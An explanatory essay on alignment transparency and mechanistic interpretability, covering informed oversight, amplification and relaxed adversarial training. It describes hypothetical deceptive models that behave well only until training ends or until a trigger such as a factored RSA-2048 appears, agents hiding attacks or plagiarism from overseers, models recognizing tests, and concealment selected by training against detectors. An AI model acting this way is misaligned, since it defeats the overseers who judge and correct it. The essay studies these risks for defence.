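# Transparency as an alignment requirement and mechanistic interpretability as a research program

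## What it means to demand transparency and to reverse-engineer a network

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that reliably pursue what their designers intend. Two of its projects concern the inside of a trained system. One is the requirement that, before anyone relies on an AI system, its overseer (the person or system that evaluates it during training or use) must be able to establish what it knows, how it reasons and what it aims at. The other is mechanistic interpretability, a research program that explains a neural network's behavior by reverse-engineering its internal computation into parts that people can understand. Alignment researchers began to build the requirement into their proposals around 2016, and since about 2020 most work on the insides of networks has been mechanistic interpretability. The two projects are distinct, though both involve looking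 inside a system. A researcher could explain much of a network's machinery and still be unable to tell an overseer whether to trust it, and an overseer could, at least in principle, get the needed assurance without any reverse-engineering.

### Why nobody can simply read a trained network

If a tax program miscalculates a refund, an engineer can open the source code, find the faulty line and usually work out what its author intended. A neural network's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values no developer chose. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a score, then run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the capabilities of such systems are learned rather than designed, so the people who built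 a system may not know how it does what it does.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The network processes each input by combining it with the weights through successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one input to the next. Because the weights don't change, they could provide a general description of the network. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear, whereas activations record what happened on a single input.

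Neither a network's activations nor its weights are easy to read directly. Activations carry rich information about what a model is computing, but a human reader sees only lists of numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Weights are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated computations. Even after researchers separate these into cleaner components, a large weight between two components can look like a working connection when the two never act together on real text.

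The reasoning that language models write out before they answer, known as the chain of thought, is easier to read because it is in plain language. But it is still an output, and a model can compute things it never writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

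### One behavior, two causes

Opacity matters partly because good behavior in tests does not establish what goal a system is pursuing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the training levels, against a wall. The agent became good at reaching it, but it could have been pursuing the coin or just moving right. Both goals lead to the same actions on those levels, so no number of further trials on them could show which one the agent had learned.

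The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. This left open whether the agent was seeking the tall wall or the right-hand side, and another set of experiments favored "move right". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably.

A better test was enough here because the agent's behavior didn't depend on whether it was being tested. Alignment researchers worry about models whose behavior does. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which introduced the term, illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching the top left corner, A, but the robot's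 own goal is to reach the top right corner, B, as often as possible across all five runs of the task. The first two runs are training, and nobody changes the robot after them.

If the robot heads for B in its first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that knows these rules therefore goes to A until training is over, because it can then reach B three times instead of once.

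A second robot whose goal really is A would take the same path in training. However many tests an overseer adds, the first robot will go to A in every one as long as it can recognize that someone might still modify it. Until deployment, the two robots differ only internally.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this example assumes a lot. The model needs a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, some grasp of what training is selecting for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. They distinguish whether these conditions can hold from whether they are likely to. At least one element of the example has since appeared in practice. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did unexpectedly well on alignment tests partly because it recognized them as tests. This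 means the test results could no longer be taken at face value, though it falls well short of showing that the model had a hidden goal.

### Evidence from behavior and evidence from inside

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts tools by the kind of evidence they provide. "Behavioral science" studies what an AI system does, which is possible even when its internal processes are opaque. "Transparency tools" give some access to those processes: the system's model of the world, its reasoning, and the factors that influence its decisions.

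Carlsmith takes behavioral evidence seriously, since people come to trust one another through behavior, without directly reading anyone's brain. Experimenters are much better placed with AI systems than with people. They can run a model on a huge variety of inputs, at computer speed and perhaps at low cost, then alter its training and run everything again. But nobody can safely test how a system behaves when it has a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, so confidence about that case has to come from cases where the opportunity is absent. A model that is scheming, meaning it hides its aims in order to gain power, will try to act in those safe cases just as a trustworthy model would. Carlsmith concludes that if it is good enough at this, it will be hard to identify by studying behavior alone.

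The chain of thought does not fit neatly into either kind of evidence. Carlsmith counts it among the transparency tools, as part of an approach called open agency, which builds a readable agent out of opaque components, much as a company's memos can make its plans readable even though its employees' brains are not. Lindsey classes reading the written reasoning as a black-box method, along with reading outputs, and reserves "white-box" for methods that inspect activations. Which classification is better depends on whether the written reasoning really drives the answer. If it doesn't, an overseer who reads it is seeing more of the model's behavior rather than the process that produced the answer.

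Interpretability is only one way to meet a transparency requirement. Carlsmith's list of transparency tools also includes open agency. A third option, by far the most speculative, is to stop relying on machine learning and build systems whose workings their engineers understand from the start.

### A requirement and a research program

The demand for transparency is older than the alignment proposals of 2016. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet approvals of Black applicants have been falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applications, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. If the algorithm is a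 complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that algorithms that take over such work should be "transparent to inspection".

Their example suggests using the kind of algorithm an auditor can read. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, quotes the passage and adds that deep learning, too, "tends to be non-transparent". Developers still built their most capable systems with deep learning, so anyone who wants transparency now has to get it from a network that is already trained and opaque.

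Later in the same chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for something stronger. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they had justified confidence that those moves would tend toward winning positions. The makers of a general AI system would also be unable to predict its actions, across thousands of situations that none of them foresaw. Since they could not check its behavior case by case, they would have to verify "what the system is trying to do". This goes beyond what the bank's auditor needs, which is to find a mechanism, the use of addresses. Later alignment proposals took up the demand to know a system's aim.

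A transparency requirement specifies what an overseer must know before trusting a system, but leaves the method open. Mechanistic interpretability gives researchers a subject to study and ways to recognize progress, without setting how much understanding is enough to justify trust. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the attempt to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. They divide reverse engineering into three steps, which are breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and checking that the descriptions are right. Researchers can do all of this well for a network that nobody proposes to deploy. Some of the goals are purely scientific, and a result can meet those without bearing on whether to trust a system.

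### Four questions for any method

Whether a given method serves the requirement depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does it establish? It might be a mechanism (these units detect an obstacle and trigger a jump), a belief (the model represents the current run as training) or an aim (the model is heading for B). These come apart. An investigator could trace every step by which the robot on the grid plans its route to A and still not know whether A is its goal or a price it pays for reaching B later.

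2. For whom? A specialist who can spend months on one behavior is not in the position of an overseer who must judge thousands of actions while training runs. The weight-by-weight analysis by Turner and colleagues is for specialists. The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turns activations into sentences that anybody can read, though the reader then has to ask whether the sentences are true.

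3. With what certainty? To show that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, an investigator needs to find one. To show that it contains none, the investigator needs a search that missed nothing. Carlsmith thinks that mechanistic approaches aim at this exhaustive kind of assurance eventually but are very far from it, and that there may be limits even in principle, since a superhuman system might think in concepts that people cannot grasp.

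4. Does it still hold if developers train the model against it? Suppose they build a detector for deception and penalize the model whenever the detector fires. Training then favors any change that keeps the detector quiet, and becoming honest is only one such change. Carlsmith distinguishes training on a detection method from merely validating with it, that is, using it to check the finished model and revising the training recipe if the check fails. Both can select for better hiding, but training on the detector seems much more likely to do so, and faster, for much the same reason that machine learning researchers avoid training on their test data. Hubinger and colleagues had already raised a version of the worry in 2019: choosing models by their internals may require a training process that is better at finding problems than the model is at concealing them.

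The fourth question sets alignment apart from most engineering. Unlike a bridge, a model under training changes in response to the instruments measuring it if its score depends on their readings.

### From 2016 to December 2026

The two projects developed in overlapping stages:

- 2016: The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem of informed oversight, which is how an overseer can learn everything a model knows that bears on how good its action is.
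- 2019: Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment. They judged selection on a model's internals desirable but out of reach, mainly because transparency methods were too weak.
- 2020: Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed to study networks through features (properties that a network represents) and circuits (connected features that together carry out a computation).
- 2023 and 2024: Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.
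- January 2025: Sharkey and colleagues, from more than a dozen organizations, published their survey of the field's open problems.
- December 2025: Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress.
- May 2026: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their text explanations had helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, among other things by exposing cases where the model believed, without saying so, that it was under evaluation.
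- August 2026: Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were still pursuing the hope of reading a network like a computer program, in a language model with a single layer.
- December 2026: Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year toward research likely to affect safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months.

Researchers have drawn five main lessons from this history. Some argue that an overseer cannot judge a model's actions without knowing what the model knows, so the central task is to draw out this knowledge. Others argue that inspection must happen during training, before a model can defeat it. A third group aims for full reverse-engineering, because they think researchers could verify how a network will behave on untested inputs only with a complete account of its features and circuits. Critics of the research program argue that it displaced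 the goal it was meant to serve. A more recent view, which led to the changes of direction in 2025 and 2026, is that partial understanding is enough if researchers test it on practical tasks.

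## The view that an overseer must know what the model knows

Paul Christiano came to transparency through reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an output, receives a score and changes to score higher next time. The overseer gives the scores and so decides what the system learns. In 2016 Christiano argued that an overseer can be better than the system at every task and still lack the one fact that makes a particular action bad. Being smarter than the system therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer will see through its tricks.

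### The problem of informed oversight

Christiano's set-up has two agents. Agent A receives an input x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer B looks at both and gives a score, B(x, y), and training changes A to raise that score. The designers care about U(x, y), which is how good the output really is, and B tries to make its score match U. The problem is to get the match close enough that when A does its best on the score, it also does its best on U.

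Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) wrote in *Informed oversight* that this works when B's score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that A has no information that would let it predict where the score is wrong. A then gains nothing by aiming at the score instead of U. If A has such information, training can find a way to exploit it.

Plagiarism is the standard example. Suppose A is asked to write an original story and instead copies a chapter from one book in a library of a million, changing the names. B reads better and faster than A but only has time for a thousand books, so its chance of finding the right one is one in a thousand. A knows the source because it did the copying, and B can't work it out just by being more intelligent. A copied chapter by a good novelist may well score higher than anything A could write, so training favors copying even if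 A has no wish to deceive anyone.

The gap can also stop B from rewarding good work. In one of Taylor's examples, A must fill in part of a Sudoku grid in a way that can be extended to a complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and submits part of the solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't contain A's part, so B can't tell A's honest work from a guess.

Christiano formalized the gap with a toy model. Let O be a one-way function (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) whose output is as long as its input. Given an n-bit input x, A picks an 8n-bit string z, appends x twice, and outputs y = O(zxx), which has 10n bits. Suppose any output with this hidden structure is worthless, so U(x, y) = 0. B sees a random-looking string of the right length and approves it.

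To catch A, B would have to search 2^(8n) possible values of z for one that reproduces y. If x has 32 bits, that is 2^256 values, or about 10^77. Making B a million times faster would reduce the exponent of 2 by only about 20. B cannot rely on general suspicion either, because at most 2^(8n) of the 2^(10n) possible outputs are forbidden, which is one in 2^64 for a 32-bit x. But if B were told the value of z, it could check whether that value reproduces y with a single computation.

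Many real tasks are easier to do than to check, even though few are built like a cryptographic puzzle. Christiano later gave the more practical example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. If the overseer rewards the agent whenever no attack is visible, it gets the same reward for hiding attacks as for stopping them. Giving the overseer all the data the agent sees doesn't fix this, because the agent may understand something in the data that the overseer misses.

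One reader suggested that the overseer should give low marks to anything it can't understand and require an explanation with each action. Christiano objected that this would reward the agent for convincing the overseer that an action is good, and he saw no argument that such a reward produces the right behavior.

### Four ways to let the overseer look inside

If the problem is that A has thoughts B doesn't, the obvious remedy is to show B those thoughts. Taylor noted that B could then use all the information A has, but would have to understand something about how A's mind works. Christiano considered several ways to do this, and each has problems.

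The simplest approach is to train only models that people can understand. If the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example had used a decision tree, an auditor could have found the rule about addresses. But this approach limits A to what such models can do. If opaque networks work better, developers who give them up fall behind those who don't, and the most capable systems remain as hard to oversee as before.

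Another approach adds a separate explainer, C, which monitors A and reports to B what A is doing. Training rewards C for explanations that help B. But C now needs the information that B lacked, which in the toy model is z. C could get z by reading A's internal state, but how to read that state is the original problem. A also scores better when C misses something, so training pushes A toward ways of working that C can't follow.

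So perhaps A should explain itself, since A has the facts. It could output an explanation along with y and be rewarded with B + λ·Info, where Info measures how much B learns about the action from the explanation and λ is the weight given to Info. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would lower B's opinion of the action, A will tend either to withhold the explanation or to choose actions because they are easy to explain.

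Some invented numbers show how both can happen at once. Say that A can do one of three things:

| What A does | B | Info | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a story and keeps quiet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writes an original story and explains it | 6 | 1 | 6 + λ |
| Writes a dull story by a recipe it can explain line by line | 2 | 3 | 2 + 3λ |

With a small λ, the silent copy wins. The original story beats the silent copy only if λ is above 4, but beats the dull story only if λ is below 2, so no value of λ makes A write the original story. With other numbers, a middle value might work. But to find that value, the designers would have to know how much A gains by hiding things, which is the sort of fact they were trying to learn from A.

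The last attempt splits the gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. B's score trains only the part of the network that chooses the action, and Info trains only the part that writes the explanation. The explaining part is therefore no longer rewarded for withholding information. But the acting part still gets the best score by choosing actions whose faults the explanation doesn't reveal. If the two parts share earlier layers, training on B's score can change those layers in ways that make the relevant facts harder to explain. If they share no layers, the explaining part is equivalent to C.

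Saunders proposed fixing this by having B remember every earlier explanation and use them all to judge each new action. A earns the Info reward only for what B could not already have worked out. The first time A plagiarizes a story, it does best to hand it in and explain the trick, because it then collects both rewards. The next time, B knows the trick and marks down a story that uses it. Each action is a separate training episode, so A has no reason to save a trick for later.

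This removes the conflict between looking good and explaining, at least for tricks that A can describe in a way that carries over to new cases. Saunders lists the drawbacks: A is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation, which makes explaining harder to learn, and for a while A may be able to carry out a trick but not yet explain it. The repair doesn't help where no explanation generalizes. The toy model seems to be such a case if B sees only outputs. Even if A described its whole method, B couldn't recognize the next string that A made with a different z. To use the explanation, B would have to look inside A and watch its computation for signs of the method. Later work on trained explainers and on eliciting latent knowledge takes up the same difficulty.

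### Amplification

This argument assumes that the overseer, B, is smarter than the model, A. Once A is more capable than any person, no person could fill that role alone. Christiano proposes building a stronger overseer through amplification, in which a person consults many copies of an AI assistant.

Suppose that a person, H, wants a superhuman personal assistant. H first trains a model, A₀, to do the work as H would do it. A₀'s judgment is no better than H's, but it is faster, and H can run many copies at once. H gives one copy a client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget, then combines their answers. H and the copies make better decisions as a team than H would alone, but the team is slow and more expensive to run. H therefore trains a new model, A₁, to reproduce the team's decisions quickly, a step called distillation. H then forms a stronger team with copies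 of A₁, and this team trains A₂. In every round, H and many copies of the previous model oversee the training of a single copy of the next one.

If imitation were perfect, the gains would compound quickly. If A₀ is useless and H consults only two copies in each round, A₁ does the work of one person, A₂ of three and A₃ of seven. After n rounds the model does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds.

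The scheme resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose network proposed moves, used a slow search to improve on them and then learned to predict the result of the search. Each game of Go also has a winner, which provides a training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks where nobody can supply such a signal, so it uses no external reward. OpenAI explains that the signal is built up by having people break a slightly larger task into pieces that the existing system can already solve, then using the combined answer to train a system to solve the larger task directly. Christiano and colleagues found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviors in algorithmic environments.

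That is good evidence that a training signal can be built from small pieces. It is much weaker evidence that people can break up a task such as judging a political strategy, or that the method would work on a model that has a reason to conceal information. A later objection is that some ways of breaking up a question include subquestions the model can't answer, and a tree of questions with this flaw can look sound unless someone unpacks all of it. In the first round, the person also has no useful copies to consult. The hope is that early models will be simple enough for people to understand with good interpretability tools alone.

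Amplification alone does not solve informed oversight. A thousand readers still can't search a library of a million books, and a team of copies of the previous model may not come up with the ideas that the new model produces. But the team is intelligent enough to understand the new model's thinking if something gives it access to that thinking. Christiano supposed that an overseer probably has to be much smarter than a model to understand its thinking deeply. If amplification can keep the overseer that much smarter, transparency research on models doing tasks within human ability could stay useful as models improve.

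### What "better informed" could mean

This view depends heavily on the idea of an overseer that knows everything the model knows, which Christiano tried to define in *Towards formalizing universality*. We can learn what the overseer believes by asking it, but the model might not report its beliefs. The definition therefore allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation, and requires the overseer to be better informed than the model under all of them. If a chess program makes a move that only makes sense if Black is winning, we may say that it believes Black is winning. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we may say that it knows the number is prime. The only restriction is that the method of attributing beliefs must not do the hard computation itself.

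Now take some third party, such as the engineer who must decide whether to rely on the system, and write 𝔼 for that person's expectations, 𝔼_B for the overseer's and 𝔼_M for the model's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼_B, 𝔼_M)] = 𝔼[𝔼_B[X] | Φ(𝔼_B, 𝔼_M)].

Whatever the engineer learns about the overseer's and the model's beliefs, the engineer's best guess about X is the estimate the engineer expects the overseer to give. For example, if the overseer estimates a 30% chance that a server change lets an attacker in and the model estimates 90%, the engineer settles on about 30%.

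Such an overseer would solve the 2016 problem, at least for situations like those in training. The overseer scores each action by its own expectation of U, so if A picks y₁ over y₂ because y₁ scores higher, the overseer expects y₁ to be better. The engineer trusts the overseer over A and therefore also expects y₁ to be better, and A has no hidden knowledge that should change the engineer's mind.

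The definition is demanding, and whether an overseer meets it depends on who is trusting the overseer. An overseer can't meet it for an engineer who knows a relevant fact that the overseer doesn't. Meeting it also means only that the engineer should expect no trick to succeed, since a model could always get lucky with an assumption that the overseer had good reason to reject. Christiano called the definition preliminary and thought none of the practical designs he listed would plausibly meet it without further mechanisms.

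Christiano's hard cases suggest what those mechanisms would have to do. In one, a model answers questions by simulating a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. The simulation in some sense contains a great deal of information about what Alice and Bob are doing, but only as particle positions. The overseer has to find a way to translate those positions into facts about people, and Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the simulation had been. He worried more about methods of reasoning that work well in practice even though nobody has an argument for why they should.

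*Towards formalizing universality* considers separately whether an overseer with unlimited powers of search would be well enough informed and whether real tools can stand in for that search. One of the practical designs is a team of people and models that uses interpretability techniques to learn what the model it oversees is thinking. The techniques have to give the overseer facts, and a diagram of the network's parts would be useful only insofar as it helped with that.

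### Ruling out the worst case

Even a well-informed overseer can score only what a system does in training. In a February 2018 essay, Christiano considered what the system might do afterward, in situations that didn't arise in training. A powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance isn't enough. He thought this difficulty was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible.

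Christiano narrowed the problem by dividing failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system meets something new, doesn't know what to do and performs badly. In a malign failure, it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. A CoinRun agent that blunders into an enemy has failed benignly. The one that ran expertly past the coin to the end of the level was closer to a malign failure, though a harmless one. Christiano doubted that anyone could eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or needed to. He conceded that the distinction isn't always clear. If a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies its guess, the search turns a small error into strong optimization for the wrong outcome.

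Once an amplified overseer can recognize malign behavior, the goal is a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophic. Christiano saw three ways to work toward this goal.

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Failures become increasingly hard to find. Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more, while the world contains far more situations than any training run. Interpretability could help the adversary by showing it where to look. It could also broaden what counts as a success to include getting the model to think in a way that seems likely to lead to catastrophe under other conditions.

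Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. This is extremely hard to prove for a model that does anything interesting, and nobody can write down precisely what "badly" means. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the overseer as the specification. Since each new overseer consists of a person and copies of an earlier model, a proof at one round could in principle justify trusting the overseer in the next.

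Transparency, the third approach, lets the overseer see what the model is thinking during training. Christiano illustrates its value with a story in which aliens simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. The aliens take some people out of the simulation and give them problems, which they solve faithfully, in large part because the aliens have weeded out everyone who didn't. The aliens might conclude from behavior alone that people always do as they are asked. If they could look inside people's heads, they might find that people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way to escape.

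Christiano then argues that transparency has better prospects against malign failures than against benign ones. Training makes a network intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the network that never does anything on those data can't become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that also runs in training, where that machinery happens to produce good behavior. The overseer can therefore examine what the model computes on the training data instead of analyzing it on every possible input. Christiano adds that the argument is very subtle and easy to get wrong.

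The robot on the three-by-three grid fits this view well. In every run, it plans its route and has to work out whether training is over, so an overseer who could see the training runs well enough could catch it working this out.

A harder example, which Shah used in a later summary of Christiano's work, is a model that behaves well until it sees that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. The model could check for this throughout training and never find it. An overseer that knew everything the model knew about its present action would find nothing wrong, because the action is good. One can hardly even say that the model "knows" it will turn on its developers. Transparency therefore has two different jobs, which Christiano kept separate. It has to reveal what the model knows about an action, so that the action can be scored, and the conditions under which the model would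 behave differently. He thought it far from obvious that the solution to either problem would look like what researchers usually call transparency.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to the 2018 essay that transparency adds safety but doesn't guarantee it, because nobody can promise that the tools will show, in a form people understand, every way a model might fail. Shah also thought the argument about training data assumed that the system would not generalize well to new situations, which is a doubtful assumption about a general intelligence.

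Christiano answered that he was not assuming this, and that a model may be perfectly intelligent in new situations. He claimed that whatever makes it intelligent there must also have done something in training, because performance in training is the only thing that made it intelligent. Shah accepted this and found that it made the argument clearer. But the reply addresses only the point about generalization. An overseer can learn from it where to look, but not whether the tools will reveal everything there. Machinery that plans well for a good purpose in training may also look much the same when it serves a bad one.

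By 2020 Shah was more optimistic. One reason was that the tools only have to make a model understandable to an overseer or adversary that grows more capable along with the model, not to people. Another was a refinement that lets the adversary describe a situation, such as a world in which RSA-2048 has been factored, without producing the factors. Shah still expected a guarantee to be hard to get, because a method could work in every case anyone had seen and fail in one that would arise only in the future.

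A developer who finds a failure must also decide how to respond. Christiano warned that repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal may leave only the failures that nobody can understand.

### How much understanding this takes

Some readers suspected that this amounts to reverse-engineering the whole model. Alex Zhu gave the example of an AI theorem prover that reasons as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, through intuitions he often couldn't justify. Zhu doubted that a team of people working in explicit steps could reproduce those intuitions. Another reader guessed that the team would have to take the prover apart, learn why it works and then reason the same way. An overseer that understood everything in a network while adjusting its weights would in effect be programming it by hand, which could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning.

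Christiano replied that an overseer may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the prover's hunches keep turning out to be provable, that record is a reason to trust the next one. The overseer needs to know more only when the prover's thinking reflects further facts that the record can't confirm. The worrying case is a prover that gives true answers to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. The overseer has to know about this plan, which the prover's answers don't reveal.

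The other reader objected that "it gives true answers" and "it gives true answers only where I can check" might be almost equally likely given the same record of answers, which seems a poor basis for safety. Christiano asked where that estimate came from. He added that a process would probably not be catastrophic if it merely gave wrong answers where nobody could check. It becomes catastrophic when it is working to make events go wrong.

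The reader then asked whether the overseer needs to understand only enough to rule out anything malign. Christiano replied that the overseer must instead understand what facts the model "knows". This requirement doesn't depend on judging what counts as malign, and it is still narrower than fully understanding what the model is doing. His example was linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. He thought a regression probably doesn't know anything that the person running it doesn't, even though running one is much easier than designing a linear model by hand. Someone who regresses house prices on floor area can leave all the arithmetic to the computer and still see what the model has learned by reading its slope and intercept.

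## The view that training itself must be watched from inside

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argues that inspecting a finished model may come too late, because a model that has already become deceptive can work against the inspectors. Hubinger would have developers look inside the model throughout training and use what they see to keep it from becoming deceptive. The tools then only have to detect that a model is becoming deceptive while it is still too unsophisticated to hide the change, rather than expose one that is already good at deceiving.

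### A minimum standard of behavior

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which came from research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, sets out a method that starts from a minimum standard called acceptability. Christiano wanted developers to be happy with any model that always meets the standard and earns a high reward on average, and he wanted enforcing it not to make a hard training problem much harder. The standard is meant to exclude malign failures, so it might forbid deceiving people or resisting correction, but it allows a model to make honest mistakes or do nothing interesting.

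Developers could simply mark down unacceptable behavior in the training score. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, and works out how much assurance it gives. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all n steps of training, and the situations it meets in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. If we start with no idea how often the model misbehaves (a uniform prior over the rate), the probability that it misbehaves at least once in m steps of deployment is

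m / (m + n + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 1% over ten thousand steps of deployment and about 50% over a million. If it takes two failures to do irreversible damage, the risk of that damage over ten thousand steps is roughly 0.01%.

These figures hold only if nothing distinguishes training from deployment. A deceptive model will look for a difference, and one reliable difference is enough to let it misbehave only in deployment. A model that found none could still misbehave at random, with some chance of doing so only after training. If it set its rate of misbehavior to maximize that chance, and got through training, it would pose almost the same 1% risk in the first case.

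### Describing a dangerous input instead of finding it

In adversarial training, one of Christiano's approaches to malign failures, an adversary looks for unacceptable behavior instead of waiting for it to come up. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). The task was to complete pieces of text without anyone in them getting injured. People, some using a tool built to help them, looked for failures in a classifier that filtered the completions, and the researchers trained the classifier to remove those failures.

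This works only if someone can write the text that makes the model fail. The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 defeats it, because the adversary would have to factor the number, while the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result. Hubinger points out that a deceptive model could use any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Another of the 2019 examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't even have shown that the trigger was possible.

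Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. For example, it could describe an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048 without finding those factors. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input.

The relaxation creates a problem of its own. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" is also a description, and no model could be safe on it. Christiano would restrict the descriptions an adversary may use. Hubinger prefers to allow nearly any description and weight it by how likely it is to come true. For a description α, the penalty on the model is

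P(α comes true in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α).

If the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the factors will occur and a 50% chance that the model would then act against its developers, the penalty is the product, 0.1. A situation with a one-in-a-million chance of arising adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the model would certainly fail in it. If the estimates are sound, the penalty can't exceed the model's total probability of behaving unacceptably, because it is the probability of one particular way of doing so. It equals the total when the description covers every failure.

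A round of training then goes as follows.

1. A person working with copies of the model examines the current version and proposes a description of a situation in which it might behave unacceptably.
2. A team of the same kind estimates the two probabilities and multiplies them.
3. Training adjusts the model to do its task well and to lower the penalty.
4. The adversary starts again on the adjusted model.

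An ordinary adversary can run the model on an input and watch what happens, but the relaxed adversary has no input to run here. It needs transparency because the evidence has to come from the model's internals, specifically whether any part of the model checks for factors and what that part would trigger.

An overseer that can't see enough should remain uncertain, which keeps the penalty high, so it doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. The harder requirement is that a good model be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it, without being much harder to find or much worse at its job. Hubinger thinks this is the most critical condition, and that the scheme has little chance of working without a way to meet it.

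Another difficulty is that the overseer consists partly of copies of the model it is judging, which will be deceptive if the model is. Hubinger suggests relying instead on an earlier version that developers still trust. If a model would need at least 1,000 steps of unsupervised training before it could fool that version, the trusted version inspects the latest model before the 1,000 steps are up. If it finds a problem, it inspects the version halfway back and keeps halving the interval, which locates the step where the problem began in about ten inspections. Developers then retrain from just before that step. Under this plan, the tools need to work only on models that could actually arise during training, which is a much weaker requirement than working on any possible model.

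### Inspection, training and architecture

Hubinger distinguishes transparency by inspection, by training and by architecture. Mark Xu's *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) compares how well each would scale to larger models, how easily a model could game it, and how much understanding it would yield.

Inspection means studying the network that training produced. Olah and colleagues, for example, looked at the 64 features in the first layer of an image classifier and judged that 28 of them were Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The method depends on repeated human judgments, so it scales badly unless researchers can automate it, and a model can fool it about as easily as it can fool people.

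Transparency by training adds a reward for being understandable. It should scale better, since nobody has to examine each part, but someone must first define "understandable" as a quantity a computer can calculate. One attempt rewarded networks that a small decision tree could imitate, but Xu reports that this didn't make them any more interpretable.

Architecture means building the system from readable parts. A decision tree is easy to follow with five variables but not with five million. MuZero, a game-playing program, combines a search that people can partly follow with neural networks, including one called the "value net". Nothing guarantees that this network computes only the value of a position. Xu also recalls an experiment in which an automated search designed an electronic circuit. One logic gate wasn't connected to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working without it, because the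 search had exploited physical effects that circuit diagrams don't show.

A reader objected that all of this fails to address the main problem. According to the reader, nobody knows what "understanding a model" means precisely enough to train a model toward it, yet each approach needs a definition to determine what to look for, reward or build. Xu largely agreed and claimed only to have offered a useful way of framing the problem.

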